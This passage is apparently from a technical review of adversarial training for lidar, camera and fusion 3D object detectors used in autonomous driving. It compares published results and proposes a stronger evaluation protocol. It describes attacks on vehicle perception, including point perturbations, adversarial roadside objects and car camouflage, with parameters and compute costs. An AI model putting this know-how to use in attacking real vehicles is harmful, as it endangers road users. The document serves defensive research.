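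The attacked version is normally harder, so the formula usually gives clean data less than half the weight, which is odd for a method meant to protect accuracy on clean data. A test on the detector PDV suggests the weighting matters less than training on both versions. Ordinary adversarial training lowered PDV's clean mAP from 75.91 to 71.65. Adding the two losses without weighting raised it to 73.59, and the balanced weights raised it to 74.34.

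The table gives mAP on KITTI for all eight detectors, on clean data and under the 10-centimetre attack that moves points.

| Detector | Clean, no adversarial training | Clean, ordinary adversarial training | Clean, balanced | Attacked, ordinary adversarial training | Attacked, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 65.62 | 70.35 | 84.99 | 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 73.19 | 76.61 | 69.71 | 78.42 |
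| PDV | 75.91 | 71.65 | 74.34 | 87.61 | 76.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 72.68 | 74.12 | 83.29 | 82.11 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 73.31 | 75.23 | 60.53 | 67.48 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 64.69 | 65.16 | 47.16 | 44.94 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 69.90 | 71.33 | 34.67 | 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 70.94 | 72.27 | 38.36 | 35.24 |

On average, ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data by 1.9 points, while the balanced version raised it by 0.3. Differences this small may partly reflect how the researchers obtained the detectors. They used published pretrained networks for the first column where they could and trained the others themselves. This might be why PV-RCNN improved on clean data even with ordinary adversarial training.

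The results under attack are little evidence of how robust the first four detectors are, because averaging the points in each voxel misdirects the attack. For PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN, balanced training reduced the average loss of accuracy on clean data from 1.9 to 0.9 points, but it also lowered accuracy under attack by 2.7 points.

Whether that compromise is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. For PointRCNN, ordinary adversarial training gained 27.87 points under attack and cost 1.68 on clean data. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of all scenes, the gain equals the cost when

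$$27.87\,q = 1.68\,(1-q)$$

which gives $q$ = 5.7 per cent. For balanced training, the figure is 1.4 per cent. Ordinary adversarial training does better than balanced training only if the attacker alters more than 30 per cent of scenes. By this measure, balanced training is the better choice at any plausible rate of attack, but no adversarial training at all is better still if attacks are very rare. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, however. An attacker can choose a moment when a missed car is likely to cause a crash, which makes robustness worth more than these averages suggest.

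The effect on clean accuracy also depends on how the attack changes the lidar points. When the training attacks removed 2 per cent of them, balanced training raised clean mAP for all eight detectors, by 2.2 points on average, and gave as much robustness as ordinary adversarial training. Lidar data often have missing points even without an attack, so this training probably also prepares the network for ordinary driving. It also raised SECOND's mAP under simulated faults, by 3.12 points when beams were missing and by 3.58 when half of each object's points were missing.

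Ordinary adversarial training with 164 added points cut clean mAP from 71.48 to 36.00 for 3DSSD and from 72.62 to 36.93 for PointRCNN. It also made both detectors less accurate under attack. Balanced training reduced clean mAP less, to 54.67 for 3DSSD and 63.14 for PointRCNN, but it did not make either detector more robust. A full lidar sweep contains tens of thousands of points, so even training that changes a small part of the input can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Both detectors work directly on individual points, and the added points may disrupt how they learn which ones belong to an object.

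### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Adversarial examples can also serve as data augmentation, which means altering training data to make it more varied. In *3D-VField*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021) wanted lidar detectors to recognise damaged cars, rare models and cars in other countries. They deformed a car's lidar points using a grid of 1,656 arrows, spaced 20 centimetres apart, that filled a car-sized box. Each point moved according to the two nearest arrows, but only towards or away from the sensor. This kept the points on the lidar's beams and roughly preserved the car's shape.

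The researchers optimise the arrows to make PointPillars miss as many cars as possible, with a limit of 30 centimetres. The same grid has to work on many cars, so it is closer to a universal attack than to a new perturbation for each scene. They sort the cars into 12 groups by the angle from which the lidar views them and make six grids for each group. During training, they deform one randomly chosen car per scene.

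They trained on 3,712 KITTI scenes and tested on 3,769 others. They then tested the same detectors, with no further training, on Waymo and on CrashD, their own set of 15,340 simulated scenes with 46,936 cars. These are the AP values for cars, before and after the augmentation:

| Detector | KITTI, moderate difficulty | Waymo | CrashD, damaged rare cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.11 → 77.13 | 40.86 → 44.61 | 22.48 → 30.37 |
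| SECOND | 78.68 → 78.56 | 42.45 → 43.51 | 32.84 → 36.14 |
| Part-A² | 79.16 → 79.26 | 49.76 → 56.08 | 52.33 → 61.34 |

Accuracy on KITTI hardly changed, while all three detectors improved on unfamiliar cars. But raising the limit on the deformation to 40 centimetres reduced PointPillars' AP on KITTI by 1 per cent, and raising it to 60 centimetres reduced it by 1.7 per cent.

Both the adversarial optimisation and the restrictions on how points move seem necessary. Random arrows with the same restrictions raised PointPillars' AP on Waymo only to 41.62, and optimised arrows without the restrictions raised it only to 40.95. The gain also depends on the number of groups. With one group or 360, AP on Waymo was slightly lower than with no adversarial augmentation. If the researchers chose 12 groups because of the Waymo results, the gain for PointPillars is probably somewhat overstated. But the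 same deformations, optimised only against PointPillars, also helped SECOND and Part-A², so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Resizing the KITTI cars to the average size of cars in Waymo is simpler and helped more there than the adversarial deformations alone. It raised PointPillars' AP to 49.27, and adding the deformations raised it to 51.32. Unlike the deformations, resizing requires some knowledge of the new location.

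Lehner and colleagues report that their deformations hid 63.4 per cent of cars from PointPillars. This attack success rate measures the deformations' effect on a detector, not how well the augmented detector resists them. Their main results include no attack on the augmented detectors.

In *Boosting 3D Object Detection with Adversarial Adaptive Data Augmentation Strategy*, Shihao Li, Jingsong Li and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial augmentation to the camera branch of fusion detectors. Their method adds a small random change to the image, then takes one step in the direction calculated to alter the image features most. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the clean and altered features. This needs no labels because it compares the two sets of features rather than using the correct boxes.

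They trained BEVFusion on nuScenes-mini, which has only ten scenes, and compared several kinds of change to the images:

| Changes to the training images | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 52.9 |
| Random noise | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| Their adversarial method | 49.6 | 53.3 |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.2 | 53.1 |

Random noise alone produced more than half of the mAP gain from the researchers' method. PGD gained more but took about twice as long to train. The method's advantage over random noise is small enough to depend on the settings, since mAP ranged from 47.9 to 49.6 as the researchers varied perturbation size. They chose the best settings on the same validation data they used to report the improvement. On KITTI, which has 7,481 labelled scenes, their method raised the mAP of a version of MVX-Net from 64.1 to 64.9. Most of that gain came from cyclists, and AP fell slightly for pedestrians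 at moderate and hard difficulty.

Training with PGD improved BEVFusion's accuracy on clean data, although training on whole-image attacks had lowered YOLO-Early's by 16 points. The tiny dataset is a likely reason. A network that sees only ten scenes can easily memorise them, and almost any variation in the images makes this harder. The same training might reduce accuracy on the full nuScenes dataset, which has a hundred times as many scenes. Li and colleagues describe their method as making detection more robust, but they did not attack any of the detectors they trained, so the PGD version may have gained accuracy without becoming harder to fool.

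## Whether the robustness holds for other attacks and newer detectors

There seems to be no published test of whether adversarial training protects BEVFusion, TransFusion or DeepInteraction from attack. The closest evidence comes from camera-only networks. One detector trained on PGD images was still vulnerable to an adversarial object. Others regained much of their accuracy against a camouflage pattern, but they had trained on that same pattern.

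### The gap in the research

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that adversarially trained any of these three detectors and then attacked it, though there may be one in a journal or a company's files. Shihao Li and colleagues trained BEVFusion on PGD images from ten scenes, but they measured its accuracy only on clean data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists Wang and colleagues' study as adversarial training for fusion detectors, but that study used YOLOv4 and AVOD.

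Results for older detectors may not apply to newer ones. The way MMF matches pixels to lidar points probably causes many of the phantom vehicles that remain after adversarial training. BEVFusion places image features by estimated depth, so it cannot fail in quite the same way, but an attacker might corrupt the depth estimates and move a car's features to the wrong place.

Newer detectors aren't necessarily more robust. Zhu and colleagues found that camera-only detectors with bird's-eye-view features were more accurate than other camera-only detectors but less robust. They think this is because the features cover all the space around the vehicle, which gives an attacker more to corrupt. If the same is true of fusion detectors, adversarial training has more vulnerability to correct in BEVFusion than it had in YOLOv4.

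### PGD training against an object beside the car

*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) attacks BEVDet, a camera-only detector that uses bird's-eye-view features. The adversarial object starts as a grey cylinder 2 metres tall and 60 centimetres across. It stands on the ground 10 centimetres from a vehicle's rear corner, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the vehicle. The attack optimises one object for all scenes and can change its colours and shape, moving each corner of the mesh by up to 10 centimetres. Optimising only the colours lowered BEVDet's mAP from 26.3 to 13.6, while optimising only the shape lowered it to 25.2.

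Researchers tested a defence by replacing 10 per cent of BEVDet's training data with images perturbed by projected gradient descent (PGD) and fine-tuning the detector for two epochs. PGD took 20 steps of 1 colour level each, with the total change limited to 8 levels. They then attacked the fine-tuned detector with the object they had optimised against the ordinary BEVDet.

The table gives the results on nuScenes, with mAP and NDS as percentages. The success rate is the drop in the number of vehicles detected when the adversarial object replaces the grey cylinder. In the rows marked "realistic", nearer vehicles and other road users can partly cover the object, which is always fully visible in the other rows.

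| BEVDet | mAP, grey → adversarial | NDS, grey → adversarial | Success rate, IoU 0.3 | Success rate, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, always visible | 26.25 → 12.98 | 35.79 → 20.97 | 61.3% | 65.7% |
| PGD-trained, always visible | 23.72 → 14.72 | 34.18 → 23.39 | 51.1% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary, realistic | 27.54 → 15.97 | 36.82 → 26.68 | 45.4% | 51.5% |
| PGD-trained, realistic | 25.14 → 17.64 | 35.18 → 27.91 | 34.6% | 38.0% |

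In the realistic test, PGD training reduced the attack's success rate by about a quarter and raised mAP under attack by 1.7 points. But with no adversarial object in the scene, it lowered mAP by 2.5 points, from 30.86 to 28.35, and NDS from 39.42 to 37.79. The training would therefore raise average mAP only if an attacker altered more than 60 per cent of all scenes, which no real attacker is likely to do.

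The weak protection is not surprising, because the object is very different from the PGD images. PGD can change any pixel, but by no more than 8 levels. The object can turn a mid-grey pixel black or white, a change of about 127 levels, but only where its surface is visible to the camera. Training a detector to ignore faint noise doesn't expose it to anything like a brightly patterned post next to a car.

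This was also a mild form of adversarial training. Li and colleagues appear to have made the PGD images before fine-tuning began, so the attacks did not adapt as the detector's weights changed. They don't report whether the trained detector resisted PGD itself. If it didn't, the experiment shows only that weak adversarial training offers little protection. They call the defence simple, and training for longer with new attacks generated at every step might work better.

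### Training on the camouflage itself

The more encouraging results come from *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, in which Linye Lyu and colleagues designed a pattern to cover a whole car. They optimised it against the camera-only detector BEVFormer-base and also used it on seven other camera-only networks. For the defence, they fine-tuned each network on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car, then tested the networks on the same pattern with different camera settings.

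Five of the networks are versions of BEVFormer, and their metric is AP for vehicles. The other three divide the ground into cells and label those that contain a vehicle. Their metric is the IoU between the labelled cells and the true ones. The camouflage lowers these scores, and the last column gives the share of that drop that training recovered.

| Network | Metric | Normal paint | Camouflage, before training | Camouflage, after training | Loss recovered |
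|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | AP | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| BEVFormer-small | AP | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | AP | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | AP | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | AP | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | IoU | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 | 141% |
| Cross View Transformer | IoU | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 | 86% |
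| SinBEVT | IoU | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 | 93% |

Training substantially restored performance in six of the models, but BEVFormer-tiny recovered only a quarter of its loss and BEVFormer-small less than half. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless describe the recovery as substantial in all the models.

Simple image filters were far less effective than adversarial training. The best one, heavy smoothing, raised BEVFormer-base's score on the camouflaged car from 0.191 to 0.283, and JPEG compression lowered the score.

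However, part of the improvement may come from extra training on simulated images, whatever the car's paint. The networks originally learned from real nuScenes images and did badly in the simulator. BEVFormer-base scored only 0.309 on the normally painted car until one epoch on 500 simulated samples raised its score to 0.618. Another 500 might help further, which could explain why Lift-Splat-Shoot did better on the camouflaged car after training than on the ordinary car before. Alternatively, the network may have learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a car. Fine-tuning on 500 more samples of the ordinary car would separate the two explanations.

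Lyu and colleagues report no results for the ordinary car after adversarial training, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the training reduces accuracy on clean data. They also stuck the printed pattern on a full-size Audi, and it hid about half of the cars that BEVFormer-base had otherwise detected, but they report results for the adversarially trained networks only in simulation.

### Known patterns and new attacks

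The camouflage experiment measures whether a network can learn to resist a pattern that its developers already have, which is useful if one design is in circulation. The experiment with BEVDet measures whether training on one type of attack helps against another, which matters more for a developer who can't predict what an attacker will build.

Adversarial training may well work on familiar attacks and fail on unfamiliar ones, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. BEVDet's fine-tuning data came from real scenes, and nine tenths of it was clean. The other networks were fine-tuned on camouflaged samples of a single car model in a simulator. A fair comparison would train separate copies of one detector on PGD images, on the object and on the camouflage, then test every copy against all three.

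Neither experiment tests the intermediate case, a new design of a familiar type. Lyu and colleagues could easily have tested this, since they already had six older patterns, two of them from their own earlier work. One of these, CNCA, lowered BEVFormer-tiny's AP to 0.404, nearly as far as their new pattern did. Running the trained networks on CNCA would show whether their robustness extends to camouflage in general or is limited to one pattern.

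Some evidence suggests that adversarial training can help against attacks not used in training. Wang and colleagues found that joint training on attacks inside car boxes often helped against attacks on the whole input. Tu and colleagues' lidar-only detector PIXOR, after adversarial training, also resisted altered couches and canoes. But the attacks in the first study were still pixel changes, and those in the second were still rooftop objects. Zhou and colleagues simulate attacks that are much less like either, such as placing a lens in front of the camera or using sound waves to disturb its stabiliser and blur the image.

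### An object made for another detector

A weakness of both experiments is that the attacker never adapts to the training. The researchers optimised the object and the camouflage against ordinary networks, then reused them on the adversarially trained ones.

Suppose pattern A lowers an ordinary detector's confidence in a car from 0.9 to 0.2, and pattern B lowers it to 0.3, so the attacker picks A. Adversarial training then raises the detector's confidence under A to 0.8 but leaves it at 0.3 under B. Testing the trained detector with A again would make it look robust, but a new search would find B.

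Results for ordinary detectors show how large this effect can be. Li and colleagues optimised an object against each of three camera-only detectors and tried every object on every detector. None of the detectors had adversarial training. These are the mAP values with the object always visible:

| Detector under attack | Grey cylinder | Object made for BEVDet | Object made for BEVDet4D | Object made for BEVFormer |
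|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 26.25 | 12.98 | 14.22 | 18.56 |
| BEVDet4D | 27.34 | 17.16 | 15.64 | 18.68 |
| BEVFormer | 34.02 | 28.29 | 28.21 | 16.52 |

BEVFormer's score fell 17.5 points with the adversarial object made to attack it, but only 5.7 points with the one made to attack BEVDet. Testing BEVFormer with only BEVDet's object would therefore understate its vulnerability by about two thirds.

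The same effect could account for some of the improvement in the PGD-trained BEVDet. The ordinary BEVDet lost 13.3 points to the object made for it, and the PGD-trained version lost 9.0 to the same object. But the ordinary BEVDet lost only 7.7 points to the object made for BEVFormer, so a mismatch between object and detector can reduce the damage by at least as much as the training appeared to. Mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because two epochs of fine-tuning probably leave BEVDet much closer to the original than BEVFormer is, and the ordinary BEVDet still lost 12.0 points to the object made for its close relative BEVDet4D. Fine-tuning BEVDet for two epochs on clean data and attacking it with the object made for the ordinary version would show how much of the improvement comes from mismatch.

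Testing with a reused object can show that a defence fails but not that it works, since a better attack could only do more harm. The finding that BEVDet remains vulnerable is therefore fairly secure, but the recovery of BEVFormer-base to 0.615 is a best case.

A stronger test freezes the trained weights $\theta'$ and gives the attacker full access to them. The attacker then looks for the object

$$\omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega\in\Omega}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(x_I^{\omega},\,x_L^{\omega};\,\theta'),\,y\big)\big]$$

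where $\Omega$ is the set of permitted shapes and colours, and $x_I^{\omega}$ and $x_L^{\omega}$ are the image and the lidar sweep with object $\omega$ in the scene. The average covers scenes set aside for building the attack, and the final test uses different ones. The attacker should start from several random objects, because a single search may get stuck.

Such a test should still include reused objects, because an object made to attack another network can do more harm than a new one when the lidar network's voxels give the attacker misleading gradients. The reported result should be the detector's worst performance against any of the objects.

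Computing time is a weak reason for leaving this out. The camouflage took about 20 hours to optimise on one graphics processor, and the object for BEVDet took about 14 hours on eight. Each patch that Cheng and colleagues made against fusion detectors took about 3 hours on one processor.

### A convincing test for a fusion detector

A good experiment would start with BEVFusion and TransFusion, because they use the image at different stages. It would compare an adversarially trained version of each detector with three controls. The first would have only ordinary training, the second would continue training on clean data for as long as the adversarial run, and the third would train on random objects. These controls matter because random objects alone gave PIXOR most of its improvement. Each version would need more than one training run to show how much the results vary by chance.

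The researchers would then attack every version through the camera alone, the lidar alone, and both together, creating a new attack each time. Testing only one branch would be misleading, because which branch is weaker varies among current detectors. Cui and colleagues gave undefended detectors data from an adversarial traffic cone. Changing only the lidar data cut BEVFusion's confidence from 0.44 to 0.24, while changing only the images cut it to 0.37. DeepInteraction was far more sensitive to the images. Its confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.05 when only the images were changed, and to 0.37 when only the lidar data was changed.

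The objects should include shapes and positions absent from training. For example, a detector trained on rooftop spheres could be tested on cubes and cylinders, both on roofs and beside cars. Li and colleagues found that all three shapes worked against an ordinary BEVDet. The patterns that emerged on the cube resembled traffic cones and pedestrians, so a new shape may also bring new colours. Position matters too. Cheng and colleagues' road patch had no effect on TransFusion, but their patch on a vehicle lowered TransFusion's average confidence in that vehicle to well below the detection threshold, so a test with only the road patch would have missed this weakness.

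The simulation also has to cover every lidar sweep that the detector uses. Cui and colleagues' attack on BEVFusion succeeded in 59 per cent of tests when they copied the cone's current points into the older sweeps, and in 82 per cent when they calculated each sweep from the vehicle's position at the time. With copied points, a defence could appear to work only because the simulation was wrong.

Finally, each version should be tested on clean data, on pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars, and with harmless objects in the scene. Missed vehicles and false detections should be reported separately, and the attacker should try to cause each in turn, because adversarial training of MMF reduced missed vehicles far more than false detections.

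Three kinds of attack, each with three shapes, require nine objects per trained detector. At 20 hours per object, that is 180 hours, or about a week on one graphics processor. Simulating the lidar and repeating the search from several starting points would add to this, but the adversarial training itself would probably still take more compute.
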